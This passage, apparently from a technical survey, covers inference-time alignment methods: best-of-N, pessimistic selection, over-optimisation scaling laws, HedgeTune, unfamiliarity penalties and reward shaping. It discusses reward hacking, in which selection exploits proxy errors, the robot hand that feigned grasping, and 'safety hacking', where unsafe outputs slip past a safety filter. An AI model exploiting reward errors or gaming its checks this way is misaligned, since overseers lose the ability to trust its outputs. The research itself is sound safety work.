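Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the returned responses gives the KL divergence from the base model, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln F. For a returned response, F behaves like the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages −1/N. Therefore

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

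The KL divergence is 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.17 for N = 64, or lower if the base model often repeats the same response. Sixteen times as many samples add only about 2.5, which makes best-of-N look like a mild intervention.

Best-of-N sampling looks like a larger departure from ordinary sampling when measured by its coverage coefficient, N² / (2N − 1), which is roughly N/2. The coefficient is 2.3 for N = 4 and 32 for N = 64. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that its average error on the selected responses is at most √(coefficient × ε²). For ε² = 0.01, that limit is 0.15 with four samples and 0.57 with 64. A reward model that is typically off by 0.1 on ordinary responses could therefore be off by more than half the scale, on average, on responses selected from 64 samples.

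### Why tuning N is not enough

Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret of best-of-N. Up to constant factors, and once N is somewhat larger than C, it is

C · ln(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The first term is the risk that the samples contain nothing as good as the comparator's responses, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk that the winner scored highest because of a reward model error, which grows with the square root of N. More samples therefore reduce the optimisation gap but can widen the specification gap. The table shows this trade-off for C = 16 and a typical error of ε = 0.01. It omits the constants and the logarithm, so only the pattern is meaningful.

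| N | Missed good responses, C/N | Mistaken scores, √(N · ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 4,096 | 0.004 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Even with the best choice of N, the upper bound on best-of-N's regret grows like the cube root of C · ε², while the lower bound for all methods grows like its square root. Cutting the reward model's typical error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore cut the lower bound by 1,000, but the upper bound for best-of-N by only about 100. A better proof wouldn't remove this difference, because Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

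Much of the comparator's advantage may come from a few rare, excellent responses, and finding them requires a large N. But a large N makes every rare response with a top score much more likely to be chosen, including those whose scores are wrong.

Best-of-N does better when the comparator doesn't depend on such extremes. If the comparator makes no response more than C∞ times likelier than the base model does, slightly more than C∞ samples reduce regret to about √(C∞ · ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, a comparator that restricts the base model to right answers raises all their probabilities by the same factor, so C∞ equals C and well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. In open-ended writing, where quality varies by degree, C∞ can be very large while C remains small.

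### InferenceTimePessimism

InferenceTimePessimism, the remedy proposed by Huang and colleagues, uses separate settings for computation and for reliance on the reward model. The number of samples N determines how much computation the method uses, and a parameter β determines how far it relies on high scores. Its target distribution maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the amount by which the method's own coverage coefficient exceeds 1. The penalty therefore directly discourages a large coverage coefficient, which would let reward errors affect the result more.

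The solution multiplies each response's base probability by

weight = (r(y) − λ) / β, or zero if r(y) is below λ,

where λ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The method approximates this distribution in three steps:

1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the weights of the N responses average 1.
3. Go through the responses, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (1 − λ) / β. Return the first one accepted, or a fresh sample if none is.

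If four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and β = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. The largest possible weight is 3, so the acceptance probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 5/6. The top-scoring response is the most likely result, with 62.5% of the total weight, whereas best-of-N would always choose it.

The cap on the weights prevents extra samples from doing harm. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the maximum score to a response that the base model produces once in a million samples. Best-of-N with a million samples has a 63% chance of drawing that response, and returns it whenever nothing else scores as high. Under the target distribution in the example, the response can become at most three times as likely, or about three in a million. Drawing more samples only brings the method closer to that distribution.

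The guarantee, again up to constants, is that regret is at most

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε² / β.

The method stays too close to the base model if β is too high and follows mistaken scores too closely if β is too low. Setting β = √(ε² / C) makes the three terms equal and matches the lower bound up to a constant. Best-of-N can't achieve this in general. The KL penalty behind the tilted distribution can't always achieve it either, whatever its β, because its weights grow exponentially with the score.

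The improvement requires more samples, on the order of 1/ε rather than the 1/ε^(2/3) that tuned best-of-N needs. Huang and colleagues show that any method that reaches the lower bound must have this dependence on ε. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level.

### The GSM8K experiments

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and on harder maths and multiple-choice questions. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem from each base model and repeatedly drew subsets. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy from the base model's, using the smallest of their four reward models (OASST, 1.4 billion parameters) and the largest (ArmoRM, about 8 billion). Best-of-N used 8,192 samples,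 and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β.

| Base model | OASST: best-of-N | OASST: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-N | ArmoRM: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N left every base model less accurate than with no adjustment. Pessimism prevented this loss but gained little, because a selection rule can't supply information that the reward model lacks. With the strong reward model, best-of-N did better than pessimism, by a wide margin on Mistral-7B. On one representative problem, no wrong answer scored as high as the best right answer under ArmoRM, so it was correct to choose the top-scoring answer there, and pessimism only made the selection worse.

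The comparison is biased towards pessimism because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a very high value. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that best-of-N is near-optimal when answers are either right or wrong. Pessimism should have a real advantage when answers have many degrees of quality, but these experiments tested that case least. A small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to show which method was better.

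### Winning comparisons instead of earning reward

Sriraman and Block object to how the framework measures success. They judge a method by its win rate (how often its response beats a fresh one from the base model under the true reward), because preference data contain comparisons rather than numerical rewards. They judge the reward model by how often it misranks two of the base model's responses. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by ten would change its squared error but not its rankings or the response best-of-N picks.

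By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, it fails on problems where a few improbable responses have very high true rewards, but missing those responses hardly affects the win rate. Too large an N still causes over-optimisation, so Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the samples. With 64 samples and M = 16, this means choosing at random among the four highest-scoring responses. This rule makes no response much more than M times as likely as before, and raising N does no harm. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the target distribution of InferenceTimePessimism does worse on win rate than this rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

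Whether win rate or average true reward is the better measure depends on what the developer intends. If the intended values treat a few responses as disasters, the average is better, because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy reply and a dangerous one as one loss each. Sriraman and Block also show that a reward model can rank almost all pairs correctly and still permit a large loss of average true reward.

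### When to trust the top scores

The GSM8K results suggest that a method should be cautious on some prompts and bold on others. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to choose between caution and boldness using the distribution of proxy scores near the maximum. They call the tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, and light when few do. In their model, the share of responses within a distance u of the top score is u^(1/κ). With κ = 2, about 32% of responses are within 0.1 of the maximum. With κ = 0.5, only 1% are.

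Their analysis compares exponential weights, as in the tilted distribution, with the linear weights of pessimism. When scores have a heavy tail, high scores are common, so aggressive selection gains little. The penalty for reward errors also grows without limit as exponential weights become steeper, but stays bounded for linear weights. When scores have a light tail, high-scoring responses are so rare that linear weights rarely select them, and exponential weights gain more.

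Best-of-Tails estimates κ for each prompt from roughly the top √N scores, using a standard statistic called the Hill estimator. It converts the estimate into a number α between 1 and 2, and weights each response by

(1 + (α − 1) · r / λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ here controls how strongly scores count. As α approaches 1 the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. For λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0 near α = 1, 36 times at α = 1.5, and 11 times at α = 2.

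Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 samples on the same three kinds of question, and on open-ended instructions with a second reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Best-of-N eventually over-optimised, and pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than pessimism without Best-of-N's later decline. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that the conversion into α is a heuristic. A more serious problem is that κ describes only the proxy scores. If a prompt has few high scores and the highest are mistakes, the method will favour those responses because the tail is light.

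### Which rewards can be learned at all

All of these results start from a trained reward model. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, start from the training data instead. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the learner knows a class of reward functions that contains the true one. For each training prompt, the learner sees several responses from the base model, labelled to show which are good. It must then pick a good response to a new prompt from a set of samples.

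Coverage again determines how many samples the learner needs. If the base model writes a good response at least 10% of the time, 37 samples are enough for the learner to fail at most 5% of the time, given sufficient training data. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of reward functions is learnable from a finite amount of data if and only if its "alignment dimension" is finite. This dimension is the length of the longest list of response pairs, each with its prompt, for which the class contains a reward function matching every possible way of labelling one response in each pair good and the other bad. If the intended values could favour either response in an unlimited number of unrelated pairs, feedback on some pairs would not help the learner predict the next.

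The successful method learns to tell the good response from the bad one in a pair, then runs a tournament among the samples, without ever scoring a response on its own. If every comparison between a good and a bad response is correct, each good response beats all the bad ones. A bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it finishes with fewer wins than any good response.

This can work where the usual procedure of learning a reward and then maximising it fails. Suppose the possible responses to each prompt have a known order, and all those up to a hidden cut-off are good. The cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts, so labels from other prompts don't reveal it, and any good-or-bad scores fixed in advance will often be wrong. Choosing the earliest response in the sample still succeeds whenever the sample contains a good one. A cautious learner, which accepts only responses that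 every remaining candidate reward function scores as good, also solves this problem. But Hanneke and colleagues give another learnable problem in which that learner accepts nothing.

The theorem covers only error-free good-or-bad labels. Learning from real preferences between responses of varying quality remains an open problem in this framework.

### Putting numbers into the theorems

To use these guarantees, a developer would need to know C and ε², both of which Huang and colleagues describe as potentially unknown. A developer can estimate them on a maths benchmark. If a base model answers a problem correctly a quarter of the time, the comparator that gives only its correct answers has C = 4, and checking the answers shows how far the reward model's scores are from the truth. For honesty or tact, the developer can check the scores only against human ratings, which have their own specification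 gap.

Measuring the error on ordinary responses may also miss the mistakes that matter. A reward model that overrates one response in 10,000 by a full point adds only 0.0001 to ε². A test on 1,000 responses would include no such response about 90% of the time, but best-of-N with 10,000 samples would draw at least one 63% of the time. The theorems account for such errors by assuming the worst case, so their guarantees are often loose.

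A developer with a record of real outcomes can avoid estimating C and ε². Schweisthal and colleagues assume a log with one response per prompt and its true reward, such as whether it solved the user's problem. Their method samples more responses to estimate F, the fraction that the reward model scores at or below the logged one, then uses the ratio N · F^(N−1) to estimate the true reward best-of-N would have achieved. A cautious version chooses an N above 1 only when the data support an improvement over the base model, and otherwise returns a single sample. On GSM8K, with a weak reward model, this version made fewer harmful choices of N than picking the N with the highest estimate.

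The estimates are least precise at large N, where over-optimisation is most likely. At N = 256, a logged response at the 99th percentile counts about twenty times as much as an average one, while a response at the median counts for almost nothing. The result therefore depends mainly on a few responses. In a simulation, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was almost nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N = 8.

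## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The guarantees in the previous section depend on errors that a developer usually can't measure. Some experiments avoid this problem by choosing a true reward that a computer can calculate. The researchers adjust a model using only the proxy, then check how much of the apparent gain is real.

### A reward model in place of human raters

In the usual design, a large reward model, called the gold reward model, replaces the human raters, and its scores count as the true reward. Researchers train smaller reward models, or proxies, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then use best-of-N or another method to optimise responses against one of these proxies, and at this stage use the gold model only to score the results. Labels from a gold model cost little, so researchers can measure the true reward of millions of responses.

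Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for this work. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the project behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing. As best-of-N or reinforcement learning pushed the proxy reward up, the true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, a simple formula fitted the curve:

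gain in true reward = d · (α − β · d), where d = √(KL divergence from the base model).

A higher α makes the true reward rise faster at first, and a higher β makes over-optimisation start sooner. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

The decline can be slow. With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 standard deviations of the true reward, with about 150 samples. It is still 0.53 at 60,000 samples and doesn't return to zero until about 24 million.

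Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true reward fell. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A base model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and didn't raise the true reward at a given KL divergence.

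The design leaves out the part of the specification gap that arises when human raters' choices misrepresent what people value. A gold model's choices are right by definition, so only the proxy's misjudgements count as errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a gold model overrates flattery, a proxy that learns to overrate it too will score well in the experiment.

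The gold model and its proxies are also similar networks, and may make the same errors, which comparing them would not reveal. It may be easier to train a small network to imitate a larger one than to predict what people want. Both problems would make the measured gap too small. On the other hand, researchers deliberately use weak proxies, and a developer with a larger reward model could probably optimise harder before the true reward fell. The finding that the true reward rises and then falls is therefore better evidence about deployed systems than the exact number of samples at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues add that their models couldn't deliberately manipulate the reward model, and that the trends might not hold for models that can.

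### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a law from a simple mathematical model and tests it.

In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable as answers. If p = 1, prompts overlap fully, and every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If p is small, a comparison made for one prompt rarely helps with another. Given M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

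σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K applies even to a method that knows every true reward, because staying close to the base model prevents it from concentrating on the rare best responses. This limit grows with √K, as the initial rise did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a given prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining responses from average ones, so the method can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The largest of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean.

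A developer can come close to this ceiling by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair to rank them all, and choosing the highest-ranked suitable one. For large M, this achieves at least the ceiling divided by √2. The same law holds when the labels are noisy, but averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

The table gives the ceiling in standard deviations of the true reward, assuming K is large enough not to matter. The last column shows the number of samples at which best-of-N's KL divergence reaches the data limit for p = 1.

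| Comparisons | Ceiling, p = 1 | Ceiling, p = 0.01 | Samples needed, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 540,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 million |

With full overlap, a thousandfold increase in comparisons raises the ceiling by only 38%. With p = 0.01, it raises the ceiling by 80%, but from a lower starting point. The law also implies that data and optimisation should grow together, with K proportional to the logarithm of M, because increasing only one soon stops producing gains.

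To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The researchers paired the responses and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. They added whole prompts at a time, so larger datasets were also more varied.

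They then optimised each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, using best-of-N and tilting, which weights the sampled responses according to the tilted distribution. For each proxy they recorded the highest true reward at any strength of optimisation.

The peak gain closely followed a + b√(ln M), with the constants a and b fitted to the data. For the smallest proxy and best-of-N, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation (an R² of 0.992), compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Its R² was between 0.970 and 0.992 across all three proxies and both methods. When Aouad and colleagues repeated the test on the two smaller proxies with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

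These results are stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly than that it follows √(ln M). A curve in ln M fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 in the first case, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Telling the two curves apart would take far more data. Another 500-fold increase in comparisons would add as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did if the gain follows ln M, and 77% as much if it follows √(ln M).

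Because the researchers fitted a and b to the data, the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the size of the ceiling. The ceiling may be too low for real reward models, because the theory treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated. A real reward model learns features, such as whether an answer addresses the question, that apply to responses it has never seen. The results are optimistic, however, because the researchers used the gold model to find the best strength of optimisation for each proxy, and a developer would have to find it without the true reward.

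### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains over-optimisation as a case of the winner's curse. When bidders at an auction estimate an item's value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much. Best-of-N likewise tends to pick responses that the proxy scores too highly, and drawing more samples gives it more such responses to pick from.

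Overrating alone doesn't make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that a response with a proxy score two points above the mean then has an expected true reward one point above the mean. Harder selection therefore still raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the proxy score.

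For the true reward to fall, the responses with the very highest proxy scores must be worse on average than those scoring slightly lower. Gao and colleagues suggest this can happen if longer answers were always better in the training data and the proxy learns to favour length even when extra text makes an answer worse. Hard optimisation then finds answers unlike any in the training data.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the response's rank by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The true reward rises up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. If its maximum is 1, best-of-N gives these averages:

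| N | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 92 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 98.5 | 0.37 |
| 156 | 99.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.03 |

The proxy ranks the bottom 92% of responses correctly. Even so, best-of-N closes at most 61% of the gap between the base model's true reward and the maximum. With 156 samples it closes none of the gap, and with more it does worse than the base model.

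Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as N grows, which would make the best N easy to find. They state it for every bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose a response is good only if its proxy score is between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then returns a good response 10% of the time with one sample, 11% with two, 1.5% with ten and 63% with 1,000, so the average true reward changes direction twice.

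The conclusion does hold if the true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy percentile rises, because averaging over best-of-N's choices can smooth out turns but can't add any. The curve then has one of four shapes:

| True reward as the proxy percentile rises | Average true reward as N grows | Khalaf and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises | Monotonic improvement |
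| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Falls | Immediate decline |

In the two middle cases, the true reward can change direction too early to see. For example, if it peaks among responses that the proxy ranks low, even a second sample lowers the average true reward.

Several of these shapes appeared when Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on the choices of a gold model called AlpacaRM. They used 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label errors or 25% random errors, and tested each proxy on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell, and this pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. With others, the true reward fell from the start. In a few cases it fell or stayed level at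 first and then rose at large N. A decline over the first few dozen samples therefore doesn't prove that more samples will never help.

### Finding the point at which to stop

If the curve has a single peak, a developer can avoid over-optimisation by stopping there. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune for finding the peak. It starts from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. It then solves for the setting at which slightly stronger optimisation would leave the average true reward unchanged. For best-of-N, the condition is that the average of

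true reward × (1/N + ln u)

over the selected responses equals zero. The factor in brackets is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones, because a larger N takes probability from the former and gives it to the latter. In the example with u¹²(1 − u), the solution is N = 12.5, which matches the peak in the table.

HedgeTune can also set the strength of two gentler methods. One is soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). When λ = 0, it ignores the scores, and as λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

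Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which keeps the highest-scoring response from a random number of samples. It draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with an average of μ. The average number of samples can therefore take any value above one, which allows finer control than a whole number N. When proxy scores are percentiles, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most about 0.007 higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average proxy reward. The tilted distribution is the solution of the RLHF objective, so a developer can approximate that solution by choosing among complete responses, without a value function.

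Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after altering the proxy so that it ranked the best responses in reverse. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. With the AlpacaRM proxies, soft best-of-N reached the same peak as best-of-N and stayed nearly level as N grew. These methods do not raise the peak much. If the proxy and the gold model disagree throughout, the best setting ignores the proxy and returns an ordinary sample.

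The main practical difficulty is that HedgeTune needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. The adjusted model then inherits the scoring model's errors. A single setting is also a compromise between prompts. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment on flattery, for example, no single N would suit every prompt.

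### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A different remedy lowers the score of any response on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network, the predictor. They train it to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the base model. The predictor should be accurate on familiar text and inaccurate on strange text, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Their method, caution, picks the response with the highest value of

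proxy reward − λ × prediction error.

InferenceTimePessimism limits how far the whole distribution of responses can move, whereas caution assesses each response separately. Caution can therefore give full weight to a high proxy score when the response looks ordinary.

Yu and colleagues used correct answers, instead of a gold model, as the true reward. Their base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and they trained the predictor only on responses to the GSM8K maths problems. They tested it on GSM8K, on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

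| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak by about three points. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best, because the reward model had become so unreliable there that giving its scores any weight made the results worse.

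The choice of features matters. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 75%. Predictors that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately worked slightly worse, apparently because they were also accurate on strange responses.

These gains may partly reflect the format of the answers. The prompt asked for the final number in a set format, and Yu and colleagues observe that caution favours responses that follow it, while the reward model tends to favour long explanations. Penalising unfamiliar responses is useful on problems that the base model often solves in a recognisable way, but it could work against intended responses that are unusual for the base model, such as firm disagreement from a model that normally flatters. The experiments don't test such cases.

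### Bounding the reward in guided decoding

When a model's usual behaviour is the problem, keeping the model close to it limits the improvement. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, exact optimisation of the RLHF objective using these values raises the share of neutral responses only to 23%. Exaggerating the difference, by scoring the responses 0 and 3, serves the user better because it raises the share to 69%.

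Unlimited exaggeration would bring back over-optimisation, so Wang and colleagues look for the best reward between 0 and a maximum B. They prove that this reward gives B to every response whose original score is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the adjusted model's average original score. In the political example with B = 3, that average is 1.69, which is between the two scores as required.

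Because the new reward has only two values, a response with a very high score gets the same reward as one just above the threshold. The bound also means that exact optimisation can't make any response more than exp(B/β) times as likely as before.

In practice, they estimate the threshold for each prompt from about ten candidates and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve. They tested this method on two forms of guided decoding: controlled decoding, which trains a value function in advance, and ARGS, which applies the reward model to each partial response. The base model was Qwen3-8B, and the prompts came from HH-RLHF (conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness) and SHP (questions from Reddit). The table gives average scores from the reward model.

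| Prompts and method | Base model | Original reward | Bounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |

The threshold matters as well as the bound. With controlled decoding on SHP, simply capping the original reward at B gave an average of 2.96, almost no improvement on the base model. With ARGS on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the bounded reward raised the average from 1.87 to 2.04 on HH-RLHF and from 2.97 to 3.29 on SHP. Controlled decoding didn't improve Llama3-8B-Instruct even with the original reward.

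These scores come from the same reward model that guided the decoding, so they show a smaller optimisation gap but are weak evidence about the specification gap. As a check, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate responses to 300 prompts. GPT-4 rated the bounded version at least as good as the original in 59% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the setting, which supports a real but modest improvement. Ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would both score above 50%.

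### When the safety filter is also a proxy

Many systems sample several responses, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the highest-scoring response that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this filter can fail to protect against the worst effects of over-optimisation, because the safety model makes mistakes too. The paper uses the term safety hacking for returning an unsafe response that passes the filter.

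The outcome depends on which of the responses that pass the filter have the highest proxy rewards. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. Best-of-N then returns an unsafe response whenever it draws at least one of them, which happens 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe response can approach 1 as N grows, however small the average errors of the safety model and the reward model are.

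They also simulated a less extreme case. Safe responses that passed the filter made up 39% of all responses and had a true reward of 0.8, while unsafe ones that passed made up 1% and had a true reward of 0.2. The proxy reward's errors were five times as large for the unsafe responses. As the number of samples increased from one to 8,192, the share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the responses that passed kept the unsafe share near its starting level, so the filter's mistakes alone didn't cause the increase.

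In a test with real language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, determined which responses counted as truly unsafe. When at least one response passed the filter, the share of top-ranked responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256.

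This increase combines two opposite trends. With more samples, it became less likely that only unsafe responses would pass the filter. But when safe and unsafe responses both passed, the highest-scoring one was increasingly likely to be unsafe. Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the responses, the filter and the safety labels the same. With Skywork, the share of unsafe selections fell as the number of samples grew, reaching 6.8% at 256 samples. Whether extra samples made the system more or less safe depended on the reward model used to rank quality.

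The percentages are less certain than the contrast between the reward models. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, so some of the "unsafe" responses may have been harmless. Ordinary users also send fewer requests of this kind.

Applying pessimistic selection after the filter limits how much optimisation can amplify the filter's mistakes. If 1% of the responses that pass are unsafe and the coverage coefficient relative to them is 2, the share of unsafe selections can't exceed 11%, whatever the number of samples. But pessimistic selection doesn't identify the unsafe responses, and it reduces the influence of the reward model's ranking whether that ranking is good or bad. With Beaver, it kept the share of unsafe selections closer to the level of random choice. With Skywork, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at 256 samples, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N, because it relied less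 on a reward model that favoured safe responses.

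## Benchmark comparisons of guided decoding with trained models

A developer can use a reward model to train the base model or to guide decoding. Benchmark studies try both from the same starting point and measure how close guided decoding comes to training. In some studies guided decoding beats a trained model, and in others it makes responses less helpful than the base model's own. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built the value function and judged the responses.

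### Learning a value function from samples

To train a value function, a developer usually samples complete responses from the base model, scores each one with the reward model, and trains a network to predict the final score from every prefix. A 100-word response that scores 0.8 gives 100 training examples, all with a target of 0.8. Training minimises the squared error, which is smallest when the network predicts the average score of the responses that share a prefix. If half the responses with a certain opening score 0.2 and half score 0.8, the network learns to predict 0.5 for that opening.

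The network that guides decoding can be much smaller than the base model. Einbinder and colleagues train three small layers that take the base model's activations as input. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model with 1 billion parameters to guide base models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Even perfect predictions of this kind don't quite reproduce the tilted distribution. The exact rule needs the average of exp(r/β), whereas most methods average the scores first and then take the exponential. Suppose one word always leads to a score of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the base model gives the two words equal probability, the usual rule keeps them equal, but the exact rule with β = 0.5 gives the second word a 61% probability, because later guidance can steer towards the ending that scores 1.

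The methods in these comparisons differ mainly in how they score an unfinished response. ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search) uses an ordinary reward model and trains nothing new. At each step it takes the base model's most likely next words and picks the one with the highest value of

log-probability under the base model + w × reward of the text so far,

where w sets the strength of the guidance. The reward model learned from complete responses, so its score for half a sentence may mean little. Chittepu and colleagues give this as the reason that ARGS performed poorly in their tests. A variant called PARGS trains the reward model on partial responses, but it labels every prefix of a rejected response as rejected, even if the response began well and went wrong near the end.

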